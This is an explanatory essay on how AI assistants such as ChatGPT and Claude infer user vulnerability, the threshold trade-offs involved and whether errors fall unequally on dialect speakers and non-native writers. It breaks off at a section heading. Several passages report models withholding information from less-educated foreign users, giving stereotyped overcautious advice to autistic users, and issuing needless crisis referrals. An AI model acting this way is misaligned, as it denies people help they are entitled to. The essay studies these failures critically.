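# Unequal errors when AI assistants infer user vulnerability from communication style

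## How AI assistants infer that a user is vulnerable

AI assistants are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic. Both companies now run software that estimates things about users, such as whether they are under 18 or thinking about suicide. If an estimate passes a set threshold, the service may hide certain content, show a crisis helpline, alert a parent or close the account.

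AI companies are under pressure to protect teenage users, and they have no good way to do so unless they can tell teenagers from adults. In ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), the CNN reporter Clare Duffy described lawsuits from families who allege that ChatGPT contributed to a child's suicide, which OpenAI disputes, and a suit that Florida filed in June 2026 over risks to minors. Duffy also cited a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported using AI chatbots every day.

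Older language software, such as filters for abusive comments, misread some groups more often than others, including dialect speakers, people writing in a second language and disabled people. If estimates of vulnerability repeat that pattern, some groups will lose access, information or privacy more often than others because of how they write. This is called differential restriction.

### From signal to action

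User-state inference means estimating a fact about a user, such as their age, distress or competence, from their conversation or how they use their account. The system gathers signals, and a model turns them into a score, typically something like a probability. A score above a threshold set by the operator triggers an action. An inference that leads to different treatment in this way is a vulnerability flag.

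The same evidence about a user can lead to different treatment depending on the threshold a company chooses. Suppose an account is two weeks old, is busiest between four and ten on weekdays, and is used mostly for conversations about algebra and a video game. The model gives it a score of 0.7 for belonging to a minor. If the company has set its threshold at 0.6, the account goes into a restricted mode for teenagers. If the threshold is 0.8, the account stays unrestricted.

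Companies rarely publish that number, but they sometimes reveal which error they would rather make. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), the post that announced the system, that it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. This default places more adults in teen mode so that fewer teenagers are left out of it.

How accurate the score needs to be depends on the action it triggers. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into categories, over active conversations on Claude.ai to look for suicide and self-harm. When the classifier flags a conversation, a banner appears with links to helplines and trained counsellors. It is meant to flag fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, so a novelist may well see the banner. That is a minor inconvenience, but an equally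 loose classifier that closed accounts would be a much bigger problem.

Some of this inference happens in the model that writes the replies rather than in a separate classifier. The model can change its tone or hold something back based on what it reads. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to recognise distress, calm the conversation down and point the user towards professional care. Anthropic does something similar through training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation starts. When the model makes the inference itself, the four steps merge into one. There may be no explicit threshold or record of a flag, and an outsider can see only that the replies have changed.

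### The states, and the evidence for them

Five states come up repeatedly, and they differ a great deal in how anyone could check them.

Being under 18 is the simplest kind of vulnerability to verify, because it depends only on a person's birth date. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can, at least in principle, prove the mistake with a document.

No document can disprove suicidal intent. OpenAI looks for explicit indicators of possible planning or intent, and separately for implicit signs of suicidal thinking, which leave more room for interpretation. Psychosis and mania are even harder to infer. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gives a working definition of psychosis as a tendency to find personal meaning in neutral events, to infer threats or hidden intent, and to settle on fixed interpretations when the evidence is unclear. It defines mania as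 elevated mood and confidence with urgency, little need for sleep and impulsive decisions. An excited founder at two in the morning could fit half of the definition of mania.

OpenAI's test for emotional reliance is whether the user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the assistant at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Low competence, the loosest of the five categories, is an impression that the user knows little about a subject, reads poorly or could not safely act on an answer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a classifier for low competence among its published safeguards. If their assistants estimate it, the chat model probably does so while determining how simply to explain something and how much to leave out.

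When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. The clinicians were grading replies, not diagnosing users, so these figures don't directly measure agreement about who is vulnerable. Still, the disagreement suggests that a system for detecting distress can't be checked against a fact as definite as a date of birth.

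Several kinds of evidence can point to these states. A disclosure is a user's own statement about themselves, such as "I'm 15" or "I have bipolar disorder". The content of a conversation can also be evidence without a disclosure, as when someone asks for help with ninth-grade homework. Account behaviour, such as the hours when a person logs in, can be observed without reading the conversation. Style cues are features of how something is written or said, such as grammar, spelling, tone and length. "idk why im like this" and "I do not know why I am like this" have the same content, so a system that scores them differently is responding to style.

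Relying on style cues can lead to unequal errors because people's styles also differ for reasons unrelated to vulnerability, such as dialect. A dialect is a variety of a language that a community shares, with its own vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. Standard English is the dialect that schools and publishers adopted. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak, and its grammar has rules that a speaker can get wrong. "She be working" means that she works regularly, while "she working" means that she is working now; standard English makes roughly the same distinction with "she works" and "she is working". AAVE speakers can leave out "is" where standard English allows the short form "she's", so "she nice" is grammatical but "I know how nice she" is not. Double negatives, as in "he don't know nothing", are grammatical in AAVE, as they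 are in Spanish. Someone who judges AAVE by the rules of standard English will therefore find errors where the writer has made none. A model that had learned to associate such "errors" with children or confusion could wrongly infer that the writer is vulnerable.

People writing in a second language may make mistakes by their own standards as well as a teacher's, but those mistakes reflect their level of English. They are poor evidence of age or state of mind.

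### What OpenAI and Anthropic run in late 2026

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. Since August, the system has also been used to place users in a separate mode, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users enter it automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The mode reduces certain sensitive content and adds study tools, and adults placed in it by mistake can leave by verifying their age. It also looks for signs that a teenager is trying to shortcut an assignment and steers them towards step-by-step help.

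OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, gives examples of the signals, including the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how and when they use the account, and how long it has existed. The January post included the user's stated age but did not mention topics. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens*, a short item in an e-commerce newsletter, reported more than 2,000 signals. That figure needs caution because OpenAI gives no count in its launch post or on the help page.

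OpenAI puts a user who claims to be 16 straight into teen mode, but a user who claims to be 30 can still end up there, because OpenAI uses age prediction as an extra check that can override the date of birth on the account. Predictions also change over time, so an adult may be switched to teen mode after months of using the ordinary version.

For distress, OpenAI relies on the trained behaviour of its models and on several other measures. It reroutes some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive a notification when the system detects acute distress. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for similar alerts. Staff also read some conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest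 Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material. Alerts can also fail, and Chakarian (2026) covered a report of one such failure in October in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

Anthropic does not allow users under 18 on Claude.ai, so it uses age flags to exclude users rather than to move them to a milder version of the product. In December 2025 the company said it would use classifiers to flag users who stated in conversation that they were minors, review those cases, and disable accounts confirmed to belong to minors. It said it was also developing a classifier for "other, more subtle conversational signs" of being underage. Gizmodo later summarised the announcement as automatic deactivation for suspected minors, which leaves out the review step.

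By May 2026, Anthropic had tightened its policy. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables accounts on "indicators of minor activity" and reinstates users who then pass an age check with Yoti, an outside verification firm. The document does not name the indicators or mention whether the classifier for subtle signs is in use, although the move from confirmed minors to indicators would be consistent with that. Anthropic also uses at least one source of information from outside the conversation. According to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, new laws in certain US states require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the results to developers, and Claude's mobile app uses those results.

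Writing style is the largest gap in what the companies have disclosed. OpenAI's published signals include no style cues, but the company presents its lists as examples, and a broad phrase like "usage patterns" could include style. OpenAI's system must also process at least part of the conversations to identify their general topics, and the company has not explained how this works or whether it works equally well for all varieties of English. Anthropic's "subtle conversational signs" is the closest either company has come to describing a style cue, and the phrase could cover slang and spelling as well as mentions of homework or bedtimes. Neither company has published the weights its model gives to different signals, the threshold it uses, or error rates by dialect, first language or disability.

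My best guess from the published material is that OpenAI's age prediction relies more on behaviour than on writing style, and that Anthropic's planned classifier relies more on the conversation. If so, the older findings about dialect apply more directly to Anthropic's classifier than to OpenAI's. Behavioural signals can also be unfair. An adult finishing high school at night may look a lot like a teenager by topic and time of day, however they write.

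### How common the states are

The best-known figures on distress date from October 2025, when OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The corresponding shares of messages were 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03%, respectively, though the 0.05% figure also counts implicit signs. OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

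OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. If the 2025 rates still held, roughly 700,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.5 million would show indicators of suicidal planning. It is unclear whether those rates still hold, because the February update gave a new user count but no new prevalence estimates.

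*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude to measure how often an assistant risks distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. It also labelled signs of vulnerability in the user. The Decoder reported vulnerable circumstances in about 1 in 300 interactions, emotional attachment in 1 in 1,200, and dependency in 1 in 2,500. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's because they count interactions rather than people, and "vulnerable" includes major life disruptions as well as acute crises. Anthropic's examples of attachment and dependency included phrases such as "I can't get through my day without you". Such phrases are evidence because of their content, so the same statement in another dialect would also be evidence, provided that the labelling model understood the dialect.

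### False alarms and misses

A system can flag a user who is not vulnerable (a false alarm) or fail to flag one who is (a miss). ChatGPT's age prediction has made both errors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults were stuck in teen mode but gives no rate. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time.

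The base rate is the share of all users who are in the state in question, and precision is the share of flagged users who really are in it. The table shows 1,000 imaginary users, of whom 100 are under 18. It uses the 12% miss rate, but the base rate and the number of false alarms are made up.

| | Under 18 | 18 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 45 (false alarms) | 133 |
| Not flagged | 12 (misses) | 855 | 867 |
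| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision is 88 out of 133, or about 66%, so about a third of the people in teen mode are adults. But the system has wrongly flagged only 5% of all adults. A company could truthfully report either figure. Precision is lower for rarer states, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its October 2025 figures.

OpenAI's weekly percentages count users in whom OpenAI's own methods detected signs of a state, so they are not quite base rates. The 0.15% figure leaves out suicidal users who never mention it, and may include users whose dark jokes the system took literally.

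The table also doesn't show who the 45 adults are. Suppose that 100 of the 900 adults write in a dialect the model often misinterprets, and that 20 of the 45 false alarms are among them. Their false alarm rate is then 20%, compared with about 3% for the other 800, even though the overall rate is still 5%.

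## Three views: infer and protect, expect unequal errors, or ask the user

People disagree about how much it matters if an assistant misjudges one group more often than another, and about the alternatives to inferring vulnerability. OpenAI and several child-safety groups want assistants to estimate who is vulnerable and accept many mistakes to protect them. Some fairness researchers and disability advocates expect those mistakes to affect mainly particular groups. Privacy and autonomy advocates would rather have assistants ask people about themselves, offer settings, and apply the same protections to everyone. Some of the people below hold parts of more than one view.

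### Infer and protect

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued directly for inference in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), writing that the company would "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". He admitted that asking some adults for ID compromises their privacy, but called this "a worthy tradeoff".

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) applied the same reasoning to the distress alerts parents can receive. A small, trained team reviews each case before an alert goes out. OpenAI conceded that some alarms would be needless, but said "it's better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

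A Tech Policy Press commentary, *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers*, welcomed OpenAI's policy of defaulting to under-18 safeguards when it is unsure of someone's age. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, agreed with the principle. In August 2026 its research arm published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which called separate, age-appropriate experiences for minors the right direction. By October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) went much further, calling on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safety features work, and to treat anyone not verified as an adult as underage.

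The reasoning behind a cautious default is a comparison of two costs. Suppose a system estimates a probability p that a user is in danger. If it flags the user, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the result is a false alarm with cost C_FA. If it does not flag the user, it is wrong with probability p, and the result is a miss with cost C_M. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_M

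which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the system should flag anyone whose probability of being in danger is above one half. If a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/51, or about 2%. Among users who score right at that threshold, the system would flag 50 people who are fine for every one who is in danger. Under this weighting, that is acceptable because 50 false alarms are together as bad as one miss.

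The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the priorities a threshold implies. In the earlier example of an imaginary account, the 0.6 threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is 1.5 times as bad as a miss, and the 0.8 threshold only if it is four times as bad. A company that thinks misses are far worse than false alarms should use a threshold much lower than either.

The number of people a 2% threshold would put in teen mode depends on the base rate. If 10% of users are under 18, as in the invented table above, a new user the system knows nothing about has a 10% chance of being a minor. The rule would put that user in teen mode, along with everyone else who had not yet given good evidence of being an adult. So for age, a strong enough preference for avoiding misses means treating everyone as a minor by default, which is close to what the institute recommends.

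Suicidal planning is much rarer, so the system would need some evidence before flagging anyone. With OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% as a rough base rate, raising the probability to 2% would take a combination of signals about 13 times as common among people planning suicide as among everyone else.

The simple rule assumes that a correct flag prevents all the harm of a miss and does no harm of its own. But an alert that reaches a parent three days late may prevent very little, and an alert to an abusive parent could make things worse. A more accurate rule would replace C_M with the harm the flag prevents, minus any harm it does to the person. This number is smaller for a weak safeguard, so the threshold should be higher.

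The rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of the users who score 2% are in danger, both overall and within each group of users. Much of the dispute about fairness is over whether this is true.

### The Common Sense Media tests

People who favour inference can point to evidence that ChatGPT misses teenagers in crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute sent it more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, about half before teen mode launched and half after. In one experiment, testers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They played four characters: a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, and a 16- and a 17-year-old with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and all included explicit statements about the crisis, but no parent account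 received an alert.

The finding is alarming, but some of the alerts may have been tested too early. While reviewing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI told the institute that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It then added this requirement to a help page. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but the institute does not give the number of each. Fowler, who presents the results on the institute's behalf in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), says that failures also occurred well after three hours. OpenAI responded that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story.

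In the institute's wider tests, which ran for weeks, four alerts did arrive. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from an account for a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline. Two alerts came, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from a second account and received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the relevant topic.

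Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) put that last result in its headline. Two in 450 is not a detection rate, because a single alert can cover a long run of messages and 199 of the prompts did not call for a crisis resource.

The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on weeks of history rather than on how serious any one conversation is. That may be right, but four alerts from two accounts are weak evidence of what triggers them. A delay after linking would also explain, at least in part, why old accounts produced alerts and new ones didn't.

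A slightly high threshold doesn't seem to explain these failures either. One tester wrote that she had cut herself before and now wanted to go deeper. Any competent classifier should score that message far above 2%, and even above 50%. The fault could lie in the account link, the human review or the way the system combines messages over time, and lowering the threshold might not fix any of those.

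Tests of age prediction also found misses. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, about things like starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies and gave the correct age, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. OpenAI has not said how long age prediction takes, so a week may have been too short, but the system should not need weeks of behavioural data to interpret an explicit statement of age.

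ChatGPT also made the opposite mistake, supplying a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the institute's clinicians judged didn't call for one. Across the 201 mental-health prompts that did call for a resource, it provided one 77% of the time before teen mode launched and 74% after. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two rounds, so teen mode may not be responsible for these shifts.

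The institute points out that a teenager who constantly sees needless referrals may have stopped reading them by the time one is important. False alarms can therefore also harm people who really are at risk, and estimates of C_FA can easily leave this harm out. Unreliable alerts pose a similar danger for parents. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents will come away from OpenAI's announcements believing that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble".

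All the test accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the institute did not compare dialects, first languages or disabilities. The tests are therefore good evidence that misses occur, but they cannot show whether some teenagers are more likely than others to go unnoticed. The institute also discloses that it takes funding from companies whose products it evaluates, and says that it keeps full editorial independence (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 2026, the web version of the same report).

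### Health advice and the person asking

Another argument for inference is that an assistant cannot give safe advice without knowing something about the person receiving it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) tested this in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health.

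The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview grade the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, and they counted scores of 3 or below as high-risk. The model first graded the answers using only the recent exchange, then graded them again with a profile of the user. The profile listed lasting facts relevant to health that the user had mentioned in earlier conversations, such as chronic illnesses, family circumstances or state of mind.

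Profiles were available for 5,657 conversations. Of those the grader had first rated low-risk, about one in four became high-risk once the grader was given the user's profile. Fitness advice changed the most, with the high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the country. Heavy lifting, for example, is fine for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone with a history of surgery. The opposite change was less common, with between 6 and 10% of the high-risk conversations moving to low-risk.

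These figures are a model's risk ratings, and nobody checked whether the users came to harm. Part of the change may come from the method, because I expect a grader given a list of someone's illnesses to become somewhat more cautious about almost any advice. Conversations with a usable profile were also riskier than average to begin with. But these effects would have to be very large to explain the whole shift, and it is hard to dispute the basic claim that the same advice can be safe for one person and unsafe for another.

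The study built its profiles from what users had said about their own lives, so it does not support guessing at vulnerability from writing style. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the information needed to avoid the harm was usually already in the user's history, and ChatGPT had used it to adjust its tone and content without adding a warning or a referral. Making better use of what users disclose would address that. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also worry that building such profiles could enable surveillance, and they suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control.

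Even an assistant that used disclosures perfectly would treat some groups differently. Once the grader had the profiles, conversations with users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk band as those with users aged 18 to 25. The researchers attribute this to what older users disclose, including more chronic conditions and medications. An assistant that added warnings on this basis would show more of them to older users, and many would be correct, so unequal treatment alone does not prove unequal error.

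Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, make a related case about companion chatbots, which play a character and keep up a relationship with the user. They followed 102 adults for two weeks and had them talk to such characters every day during the first week. Risky conversations were less predictable among participants who started out depressed, lonely or socially anxious, and they argue that fixed safeguards will struggle to protect these people. They want protections that go beyond age limits and adapt to each user's vulnerability. In their own study, however, they measured vulnerability with questionnaires because they considered automatic emotion classifiers too limited.

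### Expect unequal errors

The case against inferring vulnerability from style is that dialect and second-language habits are weak evidence of age or state of mind. People keep most of these habits whether they are 16 or 60, calm or desperate, so a classifier that relies on style will tend to make more errors about people whose backgrounds are poorly represented in its training data.

The closest published statements about AI assistants concern how they answer questions, not the flags that restrict accounts. Jad Kabbara, a researcher at MIT, worked on a study in which a model refused to discuss certain topics, including nuclear power and anatomy, with less-educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions correctly for other people. In a February 2026 MIT News article, Kabbara suggested that alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and safe, "might incentivize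 models to withhold information from certain users" for fear of misinforming them. If so, a protective aim and a low estimate of the user's competence led the model to restrict some users more than others, without any classifier or formal flag.

The article compares this to the human bias that leads native English speakers to often underestimate the intelligence and competence of non-native speakers. Software can produce a similar result without any opinion about the speaker. In Stanford HAI's *AI Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, the data scientist James Zou explained that AI-text detectors typically rely on a measure that tracks how sophisticated the writing is, which puts people writing in a second language at a disadvantage.

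Disability advocates have raised concerns that bear on what happens after a mistake. Aliya Bhatia and Ariana Aboulafia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights organisation, argued in a *Teen Vogue* op-ed that age verification would create new barriers for young disabled people, according to the organisation's newsletter. They were writing about verification rather than inference, but an adult whom ChatGPT wrongly places in teen mode has to verify their age to get out, so the same false alarm will do more harm to a group that has trouble with verification. Ridhi Shetty of the same organisation made a broader argument in the National Press Foundation's *Black, LGBT, Disabled People Face AI and Algorithmic Bias, Privacy Advocates Say* (2022), saying that private data collection builds on a history of surveilling Black, brown and disabled people, and that discrimination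 in one area feeds into others.

With a low threshold for flagging users, a small misunderstanding can matter a great deal. In an invented example about suicide risk, again with a base rate of 0.15%, a phrase appears in 20% of conversations with people in crisis and 1% of conversations with everyone else. Because the phrase is 20 times as common in a crisis, it raises the model's estimate from 0.15% to about 2.9%, which is over the 2% threshold, so the model flags the user.

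Now suppose that in one small community the phrase is an ordinary joke, which turns up in 10% of conversations with people who are fine and still in 20% of those with people in crisis. The phrase is then only twice as common in a crisis, and the correct estimate for these users is about 0.3%. A model that does not account for this will still estimate 2.9%. It will wrongly flag 10% of the community's members who are fine, compared with 1% of other people who are fine. At a threshold of 50%, the same model would not flag anyone because of that phrase alone.

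Lowering the threshold does not always widen the gap in false alarms between groups. If the threshold is low enough, the system flags everyone, so every group has the same false alarm rate. The gap is greatest when many ordinary users score near the threshold, because the small increase in score from an unfamiliar idiom is then enough to get someone flagged.

This doesn't refute the cost rule, which was meant only for accurate probabilities. If a company could correct its estimates for each community, it could keep the 2% threshold and remove most of the unfairness. The fairness critics doubt that companies will notice the problem, because an overall error rate can hide it.

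Their prediction could be wrong. OpenAI's age prediction may make little use of style. A large language model that reads a whole conversation may also recognise a dialect joke that an older filter would have treated as literal. The errors that Common Sense Media documented were mostly misses, although its testers posed as teenagers and so were unlikely to find adults wrongly placed in teen mode. Misses could also be unequal if a model recognises distress only in certain kinds of writing.

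### Ask the user

Altman's post on teen safety also contains much of the case for inferring less. He wrote that conversations with AI may become some of people's most sensitive records, and that they deserve the kind of protection the law gives to talks with a doctor or lawyer. He also quoted an internal OpenAI slogan, "Treat our adult users like adults". For example, he thought ChatGPT should help an adult write a short story that depicts a suicide.

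Altman concluded that both principles have to give way when the user may be a teenager. Critics focus on the effect on adults, since a system can identify teenagers only by examining adults too. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* described the new measures as strict and invasive. When OpenAI introduced parental controls two weeks later, Belanger (2025), in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*, reported that users were using the company's own language against it. Once age prediction was running, TechRadar found that many misclassified adults minded the extra click less than having to give more personal details to correct the mistake.

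A service can instead rely on what people choose to tell it. It can ask for a date of birth at sign-up, let users and parents adjust the settings, or ask a question in the middle of a conversation. It can also give everyone some protections, such as an easily found helpline, so that it doesn't have to work out who needs them.

Asking the user in the middle of a conversation may be the most promising of these, and the Common Sense Media tests show how it works. Before the launch of teen mode, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to prompts that called for a crisis resource contained a question, such as whether the user felt faint or had taken laxatives that day. Afterwards, only 13% did. The Youth AI Safety Institute counts this as a loss, because clinicians ask such questions to find out how much danger someone is in. People can lie in their answers, but asking "Are you safe right now?" lets a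 user whose style is unfamiliar correct a misunderstanding before it leads to a restriction.

Asking questions could also help with the health advice that looked safe until the grader saw the user's profile. A human trainer would normally ask about injuries before recommending deadlifts, and an assistant could do the same without keeping a profile of the user.

The main problem with relying on disclosure is that some of the people who most need protection will not disclose. Teenagers can give a false age, and ChatGPT never asked the institute's testers to prove their age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of age limits on chatbots, notes that company policies against child users take effect only once the company knows a user's age. A minor who says they are 19 and is believed gets no protection.

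The Youth AI Safety Institute says that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand them or don't turn them on. On ChatGPT, a teenager has to agree to link accounts with a parent and can unlink them at any time, although OpenAI then notifies the parent.

A person in crisis may say nothing, or may say something and take it back. In one of the institute's tests, a user described three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, but it also recommended talking to an adult. Fear of the consequences can also keep people silent. The 14-year-old in the alert experiment had an abusive father, and a real teenager in her position might well keep quiet if she knew that ChatGPT could email him.

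An assistant can be unfair to people who tell it about themselves, as well as to people whose state it guesses. PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice* describes an experiment in which a model advised users to turn down a social invitation nearly 75% of the time if they had mentioned being autistic, and about 15% of the time if they had not. When the researchers showed such results to 11 autistic adults, reactions varied widely, and some felt the model was relying on insulting caricatures.

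Protections for everyone avoid both problems, but they are practical only if they burden users little. Nobody loses much if every user can find a helpline. But if every adult had to use teen mode, Altman's short-story writer couldn't get help with the story.

Still, in the clearest failure in the age tests, the testers said they were 13 and the account system did nothing. OpenAI could fix that without collecting new information or inferring anything from style, and I think it should do so before adopting a more sensitive classifier. This fix would not help teenagers who never mention their age, and they are the hardest case for anyone who would rather ask than infer.

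### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and evidence could go a long way towards answering most of them.

One question is whether error rates differ between groups at all. If AAVE speakers, second-language writers and autistic people get false alarms and misses about as often as everyone else, the fairness objection largely fails, and the debate can return to how many errors are acceptable overall. Most of the evidence comes from studies of older classifiers.

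The kind of error a group suffers also matters. A higher threshold would help if a system keeps mistaking a community's jokes for suicidal thoughts, but it would make things worse if the system overlooks that community's distress. A system could make both mistakes with the same people, by overreacting to familiar phrases that they use differently and missing distress expressed in unfamiliar ones.

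Whether today's assistants act on style is a separate question. A model may be able to guess that a writer is young or poorly educated and still give the same answer it would give anyone else.

The case for inference also depends on whether audits can find unequal errors and companies can fix them. An outsider can run a matched-pair test, which gives a system the same content in two styles and compares what it does. But to check its error rates for dialect speakers, a company has to know which users speak the dialect, and collecting that information creates its own privacy problem. If audits don't work, the case for asking users is much stronger.

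The last question, how much harm a wrong restriction does, is partly about values. The 50-to-1 ratio behind the 2% threshold is only an illustration, and no single ratio can be right for both a helpline banner and a closed account. If a miss were only five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%. A user who scored 3% because the system misread an idiom would then not be restricted, and would never notice the error.

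## Do classifiers mislabel dialect speakers and non-native writers?

The best measurements of unequal errors come from studies of abusive-language filters, emotion detectors, and detectors of AI-written text. These programs don't estimate whether a user is vulnerable, but they all judge text partly by its style, and researchers have compared their errors across dialects or first languages. Whether the results apply to AI assistants depends on what caused the errors.

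### Toxicity filters

A toxicity filter scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive. To build one, developers typically collect thousands of posts, pay people to label each as offensive or not, and train a model to predict the labels. The model therefore learns the annotators' judgments, including any misreadings of what the writer meant.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, describes two 2019 studies of how classifiers treat African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of AAVE correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAVE or if its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five separately annotated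 sets of tweets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in AAVE than in standard English.

A higher rate doesn't prove that a filter is wrong, because one set of tweets could contain more abuse than another. But evidence about the annotators makes error a more likely explanation. In a 2022 study that the review also covers, toxicity labels depended partly on the annotator's beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAVE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

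Mistakes in the labels are hard to notice later. Suppose annotators wrongly label 20% of harmless tweets in AAVE as offensive, but only 10% of harmless tweets in standard English. A model that predicts these labels perfectly will make the same mistakes. If the developers then test it on tweets that the same annotators labelled, it will score 100% on both dialects, so breaking the score down by dialect won't reveal the problem.

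A filter can also make errors when every training label is correct. Researchers showed in 2018 that words for identities, such as "gay", can become false signals of toxicity if they appear mostly in abusive training examples. According to the review, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a widely used scoring service, which rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

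Recent tests still find differences between dialects. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAVE as for standard English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show how many harmless texts the model would flag. For example, 0.0088 is 8.8 times 0.001, but no sensible threshold would flag a text with either score. Ghimire also built a teaching tool that lets users move the threshold, to show that the harm from a biased score depends on where the threshold is set.

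Filters can also differ in the direction of their errors. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters that screen prompts for image generators, using AAVE and Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. A filter called NSFW-T flagged too many harmless prompts in dialect, while OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that developers use to screen text, detected too few of the toxic ones. The image generators handled the dialects about equally well, so the errors came mainly from the text filters.

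The OpenAI result is the most relevant because it concerns a recent system from a company that also runs age prediction and distress alerts. A distress classifier with the same weakness would miss dialect speakers in trouble, while people relying on the older toxicity studies would have looked for false alarms instead. But a request for a violent picture is very different from a conversation about suicide, and OpenAI may use different models for the two.

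### Emotion detectors

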